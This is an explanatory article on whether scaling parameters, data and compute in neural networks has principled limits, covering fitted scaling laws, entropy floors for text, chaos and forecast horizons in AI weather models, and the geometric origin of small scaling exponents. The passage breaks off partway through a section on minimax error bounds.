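# Theoretical limits on what scaling alone can achieve in neural networks, and what dynamical systems theory adds

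## What scaling laws say and what would count as a limit

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it learned from and the computation used to train it. The best known concern large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They describe improvement that is regular enough to forecast, but each further step requires far more resources than the one before. A fitted formula cannot settle whether this improvement has a theoretical limit, apart from the limits set by budgets. Researchers have looked for answers in information theory, statistics, the theory of computation and dynamical systems theory, which is the mathematics of things that change step by step according to a rule.

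A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, typically tens of thousands long. Given some text, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. It computes these probabilities with a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and the adjustable numbers in that series are its parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next at each point in a large body of text, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. N usually stands for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the training computation, counted in arithmetic operations. For a transformer, the design behind most current language models, C is about 6ND, because each token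 takes two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more for calculating the shifts.

The score is the loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 14%.

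### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each resource, so long as the other resources were plentiful. For parameters the law was

L = (K/N)^0.076

with K a constant of about 9 × 10^13 that depends on the choice of tokens. The exponent for data was 0.095, and for computation, divided between model and data in the best way, 0.050. These are small numbers. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and at an exponent of 0.050 it takes 2^20 times the computation, about a million times, to halve the loss. The shape of the network hardly mattered: with N constant, a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth moved the loss only slightly.

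Taken literally, the laws imply that the loss can fall to zero, which is impossible because text is not perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" for this reason. They also noticed that two of their laws eventually contradict each other. They recommended putting most of any extra computation into parameters and little into data, so the loss predicted from computation would eventually drop below the lowest loss the data law predicted for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that this might be the point where models had extracted all the reliable information in natural language.

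Much of that collision came from the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. (With data growing that fast, the 2020 data law allows the loss to fall almost exactly as fast as the 2020 computation law requires.) The earlier work had used one fixed schedule for the learning rate, the size of the shifts, in every run. Losses read off partway through a long schedule come out too high, and this distorted the comparison between long and short runs. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla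 did better across a wide range of tests. Their formula was

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the irreducible loss, the cost that an ideal predictor would still pay. The other two terms make up the reducible loss: one is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, the other the penalty for finite training. The exponents look much bigger than those of 2020, but the two sets are not comparable. The 0.34 applies only to a part of the loss above the floor, while the 0.076 applies to the whole loss.

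### A worked example

The table compares Chinchilla with a model that has ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and so needs a hundred times the computation. It uses two sets of constants: the published ones and those from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the same formula to them.

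| | Published fit, 70 billion parameters | Published fit, 700 billion | Refit, 70 billion | Refit, 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Parameter term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

On the published constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 6%, from about 1.94 to 1.81, but it cuts the reducible loss, the part that can still improve, by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason to prefer the second measure. Appending a string of random tokens to every text would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove, so it would make sense to measure the distance from the new floor. Small differences in loss can also matter a good deal. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.06 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla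 scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The floor on the loss depends on which resources grow. If the parameters increase while the data stay fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.163 and the loss cannot fall below 1.85. A lab that enlarged its models without finding more text would see the loss level off there and might mistake this limit for a property of language.

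The fitted value of E may not be reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit of the published constants to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounded exponents in the original paper. Correcting both raises E by about 0.13, as much as the whole gain from the hundredfold increase in computation. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates in computation. This matters for E because it is an extrapolation to infinity. Independent estimates of the irreducible loss have to come from studying the data.

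### Three kinds of limit

The simplest kind of limit is a floor on the loss. If a text contains the results of fair coin tosses, any predictor's average loss on them is at least 0.69 nats per toss, however many parameters it has. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) generalizes this limit to any task. The input resolves some share of the uncertainty about the right output, and no model of any size can resolve more than that share, because processing the input can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. This limit depends on the input. A bigger model will not reliably give a figure that appears only in a private report, but a small model will if it has the report to read. Majumdar therefore separates the uncertainty that more context could resolve from the uncertainty that remains because the task has no determinate answer, as with much creative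 writing.

A small exponent slows progress but does not stop it. If the computation for the enlarged model in the example were multiplied by another million, with a thousand times more parameters and a thousand times more data, the published formula would give a loss of about 1.71, still above the floor of 1.69. Each halving of the reducible loss takes roughly 100 times more computation. If both exponents were twice as large, it would take about 10 times more. Whether further progress is affordable therefore depends on both the exponents and the price of computation, and anyone who calls unaffordability a limit should state the budget. A small exponent would be a limit in principle if a proof showed that no training method could beat it on a given kind of data. No such proof exists for realistic networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026)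 reports that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents from the properties of the data and the network.

The remaining kind of limit is a task that a given design cannot do at any size. For example, a network whose layers only multiply by constants and add always computes a formula of the form a + bx + cy from two inputs x and y, however many layers and neurons it has. Such a network cannot output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For any formula of that form, the outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sum as the outputs at (0,1) and (1,0), but the task requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2. Applying a function with a single bend between two layers removes this obstacle.

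Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, similarly distinguish where scaling helps, where it saturates and where it cannot progress. Their example of the last is the halting problem, which is to decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Because this limit applies to every computer program, it gives no reason to expect trouble from scaling neural networks in particular. Tasks are more informative when some ordinary program does them easily but a fixed network design cannot do them at any size. A loss curve may not reveal such tasks. If a task accounts for one token in a million, total failure at it barely changes the average loss.

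Shortages of money, power or chips stop N, D and C from growing, whereas a principled limit concerns what happens when they do grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) names energy, semiconductor supply and regulation as possible constraints on computation, and any of these could flatten progress for years. A new power plant or a cheaper chip would then restart progress without contradicting any theorem about networks. Shortages and principled limits produce the same flat stretch on a chart of results against time, but they are easier to tell apart on a chart of results against computation.

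### What "scaling alone" holds fixed

Scaling alone means increasing parameters, training data and training computation while keeping the network design, the training objective and the way people use the model the same. The definition is deliberately strict because most of the known limits can be eased or removed by changing something other than scale. Adding a document to the input lowers the error floor, and putting a nonlinear function between the layers lets a network do a task that was impossible without one. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, changes how the model is used and gives it more steps of computation than its layers provide. "Scaling alone has a limit" is therefore a much weaker claim than "AI has a limit", though people often cite arguments for the first in support of the second.

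Even the exponent can depend on the design. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. This widening gap points to different exponents, so a forecast based on LSTMs alone would have been too pessimistic, increasingly so at larger scales. Most other changes from the period, such as those to activation functions and normalization, modestly reduced the computation needed and left the exponent about the same. The experiments used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and LSTMs might do better with more tuning. But Kaplan and colleagues had already found that LSTMs kept up with transformers on the early tokens of a passage and fell behind on later ones,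 which suggests a real difference between the designs.

Making a network bigger requires a rule that sets how large the starting weights are and how far each training step moves them as the width grows. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) widened an image classifier under one commonly used rule, and the test loss got worse, which could be mistaken for a limit on size. Under that rule, training changes the network's internal signals by an amount that shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so a very wide network learns almost no features of its own. With a rule that keeps those changes the same size at every width, wider networks did better. The rule for enlarging the network is part of the fixed design, and a claimed limit on scaling should come with evidence that a bad rule did not produce it.

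### Dynamical systems

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that gives the next state. Let the state be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let the rule be

next x = 1.5 × x × (1 − x)

This rule leaves two states unchanged, 0 and 1/3, which are called fixed points. A sequence that starts at 0.01, close to 0, continues 0.015, 0.022, 0.032, 0.047, and reaches 0.25 after ten steps and 0.333 after twenty. One that starts at 0.5 continues 0.375, 0.352, 0.342, also approaching 1/3. So 1/3 is stable and 0 is unstable, because of the slope of the rule at each point. The slope at 0 is 1.5, so a small gap between the state and 0 grows by half at every step. At 1/3 the slope is 0.5, so a small gap halves at every step.

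An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states return. It can be a fixed point like 1/3, a cycle that repeats forever, or something more complicated. A saddle needs at least two dimensions because it attracts in some directions and repels in others, as (0, 0) does under the rule "halve the first number, double the second". A system that approaches a saddle along an attracting direction can stay near it for a long time before leaving. The Lyapunov exponent is the average, over many steps, of the logarithm of the factor by which a small gap grows or shrinks. In the earlier example, it is 0.41 for a system at 0 and −0.69 for one at 1/3. When the exponent is positive, small errors grow exponentially, which makes long-range prediction hard.

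All of these are properties of one particular rule, and enlarging a network changes the rule. Showing that one network settles into a certain state therefore establishes a limit on scaling only if every larger network of the same design can be shown to settle there too. How hard that is depends on which process is treated as the dynamical system, and the study of scaling offers four possibilities.

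One kind of limit comes from the process that produces the data. Weather is the standard example. The laws governing it determine how much of the future anyone can predict from past measurements. A bigger model doesn't change those laws, so a limit of this kind applies to models of every size.

The second is inside the network, where the state is the list of activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) and each layer is one step. In many modern designs, including transformers, the step has the form "new activations = old activations + a correction computed from them". A network has a finite number of layers, so results about long-run behavior apply only if it has enough of them.

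Training is the third, and its state is the full set of weights. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is the rule "new weights = old weights − learning rate × slope of the loss". Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, call the movement of activations "dynamics on the network" and the movement of weights "dynamics of the network". The test from the numerical example also applies here. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, each step multiplies the remaining distance by (1 − learning rate × curvature). The bottom attracts if the curvature is below 2 divided by the learning rate and repels if it is above.

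The fourth appears when people or programs feed a model's text back to it as input. The state is the text, and one call to the model is one step. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for fifteen rounds. Although many wordings were possible, the sentences tended to settle into a two-step attractor cycle, alternating between two similar groups of phrasings so that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier.

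## Unpredictable data and chaotic systems

Data can be unpredictable either because the process that produces it is random or because that process follows an exact rule from a starting state that nobody can measure exactly. In both cases, the unpredictability sets a floor on the average loss.

The entropy rate of the source sets this floor on average loss. An ideal predictor, one that knows the true probabilities, has an average loss equal to the entropy of the next symbol given the known past. On average, knowing more of the past lowers this entropy or leaves it unchanged. The entropy rate is the value it approaches as the known past grows longer.

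### Why no predictor can beat the entropy rate

Let p stand for the true probabilities of the tokens that could follow some text, and q for the probabilities a model gives them. The model's expected loss at that point is the cross-entropy, and it splits exactly into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the source, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, −Σ p ln(q/p), which is the extra loss from using q when the true distribution is p. It is zero only when q and p agree, and it is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x. This means Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

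Suppose it rains on 70% of days in some town, at random. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 70% every day has an average loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy. The average loss is 0.693 for a forecaster who always gives 50%, and 0.765 for one who always gives 90%. A forecaster with a barometer might get below 0.611, but only because the barometer adds information about the next day.

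The inequality also holds on average over all texts. A model with a limited context cannot have an expected loss below the entropy of the next token given that context, and that entropy is never below the entropy rate. This applies only to test data that is new to the model. A model that memorized a record of coin tosses during training can reach zero loss on that record. The argument also assumes that text comes from a source with stable statistics, which is an idealization, since people write about different things every year.

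### Estimates for English

Nobody knows the true probabilities for text, so its entropy rate has to be estimated indirectly. The first good estimate, in Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson letter by letter, using a 27-symbol alphabet that included the space, and tried again after each miss. Shannon then replaced each letter with the number of guesses it had taken. A second person who guessed in the same way could rebuild the text from these numbers, so they contain all the information in the text. Their frequencies therefore give an upper bound on its entropy.

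Letter frequencies alone gave an entropy of 4.03 bits per letter. (One bit, or 0.69 nats, is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) When the subject knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples were small and the estimates are noisy. For instance, the upper bound rises from 1.8 bits with 7 letters of context to 2.3 bits with 11, although extra context cannot raise the true entropy.

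The irreducible loss E in a fitted scaling law is a more recent estimate of the entropy of text. The published value of 1.69 nats per token and the refitted value of 1.82 are both about 0.5 to 0.65 bits per character, assuming four to five characters per token. That is close to Shannon's lower bound, though the texts and alphabets differ. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their refitted value, so the published value is about four standard errors below it.

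The real uncertainty is probably larger. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of scaling data in the usual way, then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread came from fitting programs that stopped short of the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. Estimating E requires extrapolating even further than these forecasts do.

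Even a perfectly measured E would be only an upper bound on the entropy of the text. E is the loss that would remain if a particular design had unlimited parameters and data. If the design has some error that size never removes, the divergence does not shrink to zero, and the fit includes the remainder in E.

The loss also depends on the amount of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web pages, the loss per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, a hundred times further than Shannon had gone, with no sign of a plateau. On Wikipedia it was still falling slowly well past 1,000 characters, while on poems it seemed to level off. These losses are also only upper bounds on the entropy, because the models are imperfect. But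 Scheibner and colleagues also counted how often pairs of characters occur at various distances from each other, which requires no model. They found weak correlations across thousands of characters, so the long-range structure is in the text itself.

They also tracked one model's loss during training. At short context lengths, the loss soon came close to its final value, but at long ones it improved much more slowly. The average loss over all positions could therefore appear to have almost levelled off while the model was still learning to use distant text.

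### Hilberg's law

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew Shannon's results on logarithmic axes. A dozen points fell roughly on a straight line, as *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) recounts, and Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a passage of n characters grows like the square root of n. Taken literally, this means that the entropy per character falls towards zero and English has no floor at all. A weaker form of the law allows for a steady rate as well:

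entropy of n characters = h × n + A × n^β

The uncertainty about the next character exceeds the entropy rate h by an amount that shrinks as n^(β−1), where n is the context length and β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, as Hilberg thought, cutting this excess to a tenth requires 100 times as much context. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, cites estimates of about 0.8, which come from a compression program and vary little between languages. At 0.8, the same reduction requires 100,000 times as much context.

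When uncertainty decays this slowly, measurements over any practical range can fit very different floors. The table compares two invented sources. After n characters, the uncertainty in bits per character is 0.3 + 0.7 × (n/100)^−0.2 for the first and (n/100)^−0.119 for the second.

| Characters of context | Source with a floor of 0.3 | Source with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
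| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0 |

Scheibner and colleagues extended Shannon's range to include 100 to 10,000 characters. Within that added range, the two sources differ by at most 0.02 bits, which a model's imperfections could easily hide.

Measuring how much the first half of a text reveals about the second half does not show whether h is zero either, which follows from the algebra in *L²M* (2025). This shared information equals the sum of the two halves' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. For a text of length n, the steady part adds h × n/2 for each half and subtracts h × n for the whole, so it cancels. The remainder grows as n^β whatever the value of h.

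Most researchers suppose that the entropy rate h is above zero for natural language. Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, considers the evidence for a zero rate weak, since Hilberg had data for only 100 letters and fits of a power law plus a constant are numerically unstable. But the paper shows that zero is mathematically possible by constructing a random process that obeys Hilberg's law and has an entropy rate of exactly zero. The process interleaves repeating patterns of many different lengths, each with a random starting point. Once a pattern has appeared, its later appearances are predictable, so all the surprise comes from new patterns, which keep appearing but ever more rarely. English may not resemble this process at all. Still, anyone who quotes a floor for text should state the context length, because the floor at 2,000 tokens is better supported than the floor for unlimited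 context.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A rule with no randomness can also produce entropy. One such rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and subtracts 1 whenever the result reaches 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, the sequence is 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The slope of the rule is 2, so small gaps between nearby numbers double at every step and the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

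Suppose an observer records only whether x is in the lower half (0) or the upper half (1). Starting from 0.3, the record begins 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which are the first binary digits of 0.3. If the starting number is random, its digits behave like fair coin tosses, so seeing the first thousand doesn't help predict the next one. The entropy rate of the record is ln 2 nats per step, the same as the Lyapunov exponent. All the unpredictability comes from digits of the starting state that the observer has not yet seen.

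Pesin's formula generalizes this result to systems with several dimensions, which have one Lyapunov exponent for each independent direction in which a gap can grow or shrink. The entropy rate equals the sum of the positive exponents for a large class of smooth chaotic systems, those whose long-run behavior is spread smoothly along the directions in which gaps grow. For other smooth systems, the sum is only an upper limit on the entropy rate. This entropy rate is the highest that any record of finite resolution can have, so a coarser record may be easier to predict.

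Here dynamical systems theory supplies a limit on scaling rather than only describing one. No matter how large a network is, if it predicts the finest record of a chaotic system of this kind, its average loss per step cannot be less than the sum of the system's positive Lyapunov exponents. The formula is of little use for text because nobody has equations for the process that produces it.

The exponent also determines how far ahead a forecast can reach. If a measurement starts with an error e and gaps grow at the rate λ, the error after a time T is e × exp(λT). Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

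T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. The error growth rate λ is then ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. Making the starting measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the useful forecast by ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds 20 more. Model size does not appear in the formula. A better model removes modeling errors but cannot correct the error in the starting measurement.

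By this formula there is still no absolute horizon, because a sufficiently precise measurement buys any number of days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is worse than that. It contains motions of every size, from weather systems thousands of kilometers across down to small eddies, and small motions change faster than large ones. An error in the small motions soon spoils somewhat larger ones, and so on upward. In one standard theory of turbulence, the time needed at each stage is proportional to the size of the motion to the power 2/3, so each halving of the size multiplies the time by 0.63. If the last and largest stage takes 5 days, the one before takes 3.1, the one before that 2.0, and the sum of the infinite series is 13.5 days. Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever shorter times, and the total never passes 13.5 days. (The 5 days are only an illustration.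 Lorenz's own estimate for the largest motions was a few weeks.)

### AI weather models

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Typically, a network takes the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then repeats this step to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, although an earlier estimate had put the training data required at about 10^30 years. That estimate was far too pessimistic, but it concerned how much data a method needs, not how far ahead the weather is predictable.

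Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather, an early successful neural weather model, lacks the butterfly effect in Lorenz's strong sense. In physics-based simulations, the tiniest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in Pangu-Weather errors grew at the same moderate exponential rate however small they were. If the atmosphere behaved like that, ever better measurements would extend forecasts without limit.

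In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This produced useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead, but the method can't be used for real forecasts because it requires knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast, since the same starting states improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts much less. The result shows that GraphCast can stay close to the real weather for a month, but it is weak evidence about how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted if GraphCast doesn't reproduce the fast growth of small errors.

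Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, forecast them well, but their Lyapunov exponent was about one-eighth that of the true system. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts were about 7 times worse. The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time is skillful to 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time, but small errors in the one-hour version grow almost as they do in a physics-based model.

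A trained network's Lyapunov exponent can therefore be very different from that of the system it predicts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one was skillful up to 6.5 days into the past. This is practically impossible with physical equations, because errors grow explosively when time runs in reverse. But slow error growth in a network does not extend how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, since the real small-scale disturbances occur whether or not the network represents them.

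Newer models that produce a range of forecasts do not clearly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models, all starting on the same day in June 2021. In all four, differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. At scales of about 400 kilometers, NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and learned components, began with less than a tenth of the spread in the physics-based reference and never caught up. The other three began with spread already near its maximum at that scale, so they could not show fast growth. The finding at that scale therefore rests on one model working near the limit of its resolution.

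Weather forecasts have long fallen short of the true horizon, wherever it lies. They have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast became about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years before. Because the atmosphere did not become more predictable in that time, imperfect models and measurements, rather than an absolute horizon, must have limited the earlier forecasts.

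### Learned models outside their training regime

A forecast can also fail when conditions move beyond anything in the training data, as when a climate or an ecosystem passes a tipping point. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved why one class of learned models fails in this situation. These models learn a family of related systems at once. In the simplest version, a single number, called the feature, adjusts the network's weights for each system. After training, the feature usually tracks a real control parameter, such as the infection rate in an epidemic. To predict a new regime, researchers move the feature beyond its training range.

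The feature controls both where the fixed points are and the slopes of the rule near them, but in many real systems these change at different rates. In Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, for example, the fixed points move roughly as the square root of the control parameter, while the slopes change in proportion to it. Trede and colleagues show that if the weights depend linearly on one feature, the model cannot get both right at large parameter values. If its slopes grow in proportion to the parameter, its fixed points move at most logarithmically, and with some common activation functions they eventually stop moving.

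More data from the old regime cannot remove this mismatch, because it comes from the form of the model. Enlarging the model with a second, unrestricted feature did not solve the problem in their experiments either, but giving the slopes one feature and the positions another did. Trede and colleagues trained such networks on a model of an oscillator, using only parameter values at which it settles to a fixed point. The networks correctly predicted that it would begin to oscillate at other values and stop again at values further away.

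Part of the limit remains after the redesign because, when a network advances in fixed time steps, the true dependence on the control parameter includes a squared term that a linear feature cannot reproduce. Trede and colleagues use this to derive a formula for how far an extrapolation remains reliable. Their theorems assume that the parameter enters the true equations linearly, or can be rewritten so that it does, and they do not cover learned models in general.

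### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Language tasks have no known Lyapunov exponents, but the entropy argument still applies to them, and Majumdar uses it to define a ceiling for each task. Let X be the prompt and Y the output that the task calls for. The ceiling is

R* = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the output carries 10 bits and 4 of them remain uncertain, the ceiling is 0.6. No model's output can then share more than 60% of the information in Y. For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, Majumdar sets the ceiling at 1.

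"Reliability" here means shared information, not correctness. Many programs can meet the same specification, so a model could always write a correct one and still be unable to predict which one the reference solution is. Majumdar deals with this by counting all programs that pass the same tests as one output. The ceiling then depends on both the text and which outputs the user regards as equivalent.

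The proof also assumes that the prompt is the model's only source of information about the answer. This holds for a password that someone made up this morning, but not for a fact in an encyclopedia that the model has trained on, because the weights store that fact. If the answer to a factual question is instead treated as fixed, so that the prompt determines it, the ceiling is 1 and excludes nothing. Either way, the proof does not rule out a larger model answering more factual questions by remembering more.

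The ceiling accounts for missing information but not for the computation a task requires, so a task with a ceiling of 1 can still be infeasible. For example, a large number completely determines its prime factors, so factoring has a ceiling of 1, yet no known method can factor very large numbers on ordinary computers in a reasonable time.

Majumdar also derives a minimum failure rate from the ceiling, but this bound is weak for ordinary prose. For example, text might have at most 1.94 nats of entropy per token, which is Chinchilla's loss by the published formula, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 10.8. Even if the prompt reveals nothing and only an exact copy of the reference counts as success, the derived minimum is at most 18%, although the true failure rate for a long passage would be almost 100%.

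As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models have nearly equal scores. Those scores are close to perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. The theory predicts this pattern, but inconsistent graders, or a scale on which nobody awards full marks, could also produce it. Majumdar acknowledges that the ceiling cannot be observed directly.

### Average loss and ability

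The main objection to reading any of these floors as a limit on AI is that average loss does not directly measure ability. Most tokens in a text matter little to whether its argument is correct, and many are easy to predict. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, an increasing share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a piece of reasoning succeeds, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.022 nats, about a third of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, but the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. A loss curve that is almost flat near its floor is compatible with gains like this but does not guarantee them, since the last reductions in loss might just as well come from guessing names and typing errors.

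Reaching the floor would also take more ability than it may seem. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. A number determines its prime factors, so they have zero entropy once the number is given, and a predictor that reached the floor on this page would have to factor every number as it read. The people who wrote the page could have chosen the factors first and multiplied them, so an ideal predictor of human text would be far more capable in this respect than the people who wrote it.

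Finally, the floor applies only to a given set of information, which users of a model can add to. Majumdar proves that extra context raises a task's ceiling in proportion to the information it adds about the answer. A tool that looks up facts has the same effect as a document in the prompt. A new satellite similarly helps weather forecasting. It doesn't change the atmosphere's Lyapunov exponents, but it reduces the error in the starting state, so forecasts can extend more days ahead, up to Lorenz's finite horizon.

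## Why gains from scale come slowly

A language model's reducible loss, the part above its floor, falls roughly as a power of each resource, and the exponent determines how much more of that resource an improvement requires. If the reducible loss falls as N^−α, where N is the number of parameters, halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters. With Chinchilla's exponents for parameters and data, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 100 times the computation, but it would take only 4 times if both exponents were 1. Theorists have tried to explain why the exponents are so small, and they disagree about whether anything could raise them.

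### Data with many dimensions

One explanation is geometric. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of faces differ in far fewer independent ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The number of these ways is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d. The possible face photographs form a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of all pixel values. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network divides this surface into small cells and fits a simple function in each one.

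If the cells have side h, covering the surface takes a number of cells proportional to h^−d. Each cell uses up a fixed number of parameters, so N is also proportional to h^−d. Networks with ReLU, a common activation function with a single bend, fit a flat piece in each cell, and the error of a flat fit to a smooth curve is proportional to h². The squared error is therefore proportional to h⁴. So is the extra loss from slightly wrong probabilities, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as the square of a small error. Since h is proportional to N^(−1/d), this gives

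reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

For d = 10, the exponent is 0.4, and halving the reducible loss takes 5.7 times as many parameters. For d = 40, the exponent is 0.1, and the same reduction takes 1,024 times as many. This also explains why the power laws hold over such a wide range of network sizes. At d = 40, halving the side of every cell takes 2^40 (about a trillion) times as many parameters, so a network can grow by many orders of magnitude before there is no finer detail left to resolve.

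The theory did well when Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension themselves. They trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and estimated d from the distances between neighboring activation vectors in the students. The value of 4/α was close to d. The theory also fit simple classifiers of small photographs, but it did not fit language models. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a d of about 53, while the activations of a small GPT-2 model had a dimension of at least 90. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 describes the reducible loss, as the theory does, but it implies a d of only about 12, which is even further from 90.

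This is consistent with the theory, which shows only that a network can achieve an exponent of at least 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan expected larger exponents wherever the function to be learned has some simple structure. Even an exact measurement of the dimension of text would therefore not predict the exponent.

### A bound that no method can beat

A principled limit needs the opposite kind of result, a proof that no method can do better. The statistician Charles Stone proved one in 1982. A learner sees n examples of an unknown function of d inputs, with random noise added to each output, and knows only that the function is smooth, with s bounded derivatives. Stone showed that no method can guarantee an average squared error that falls faster than

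n^(−2s/(2s+d))

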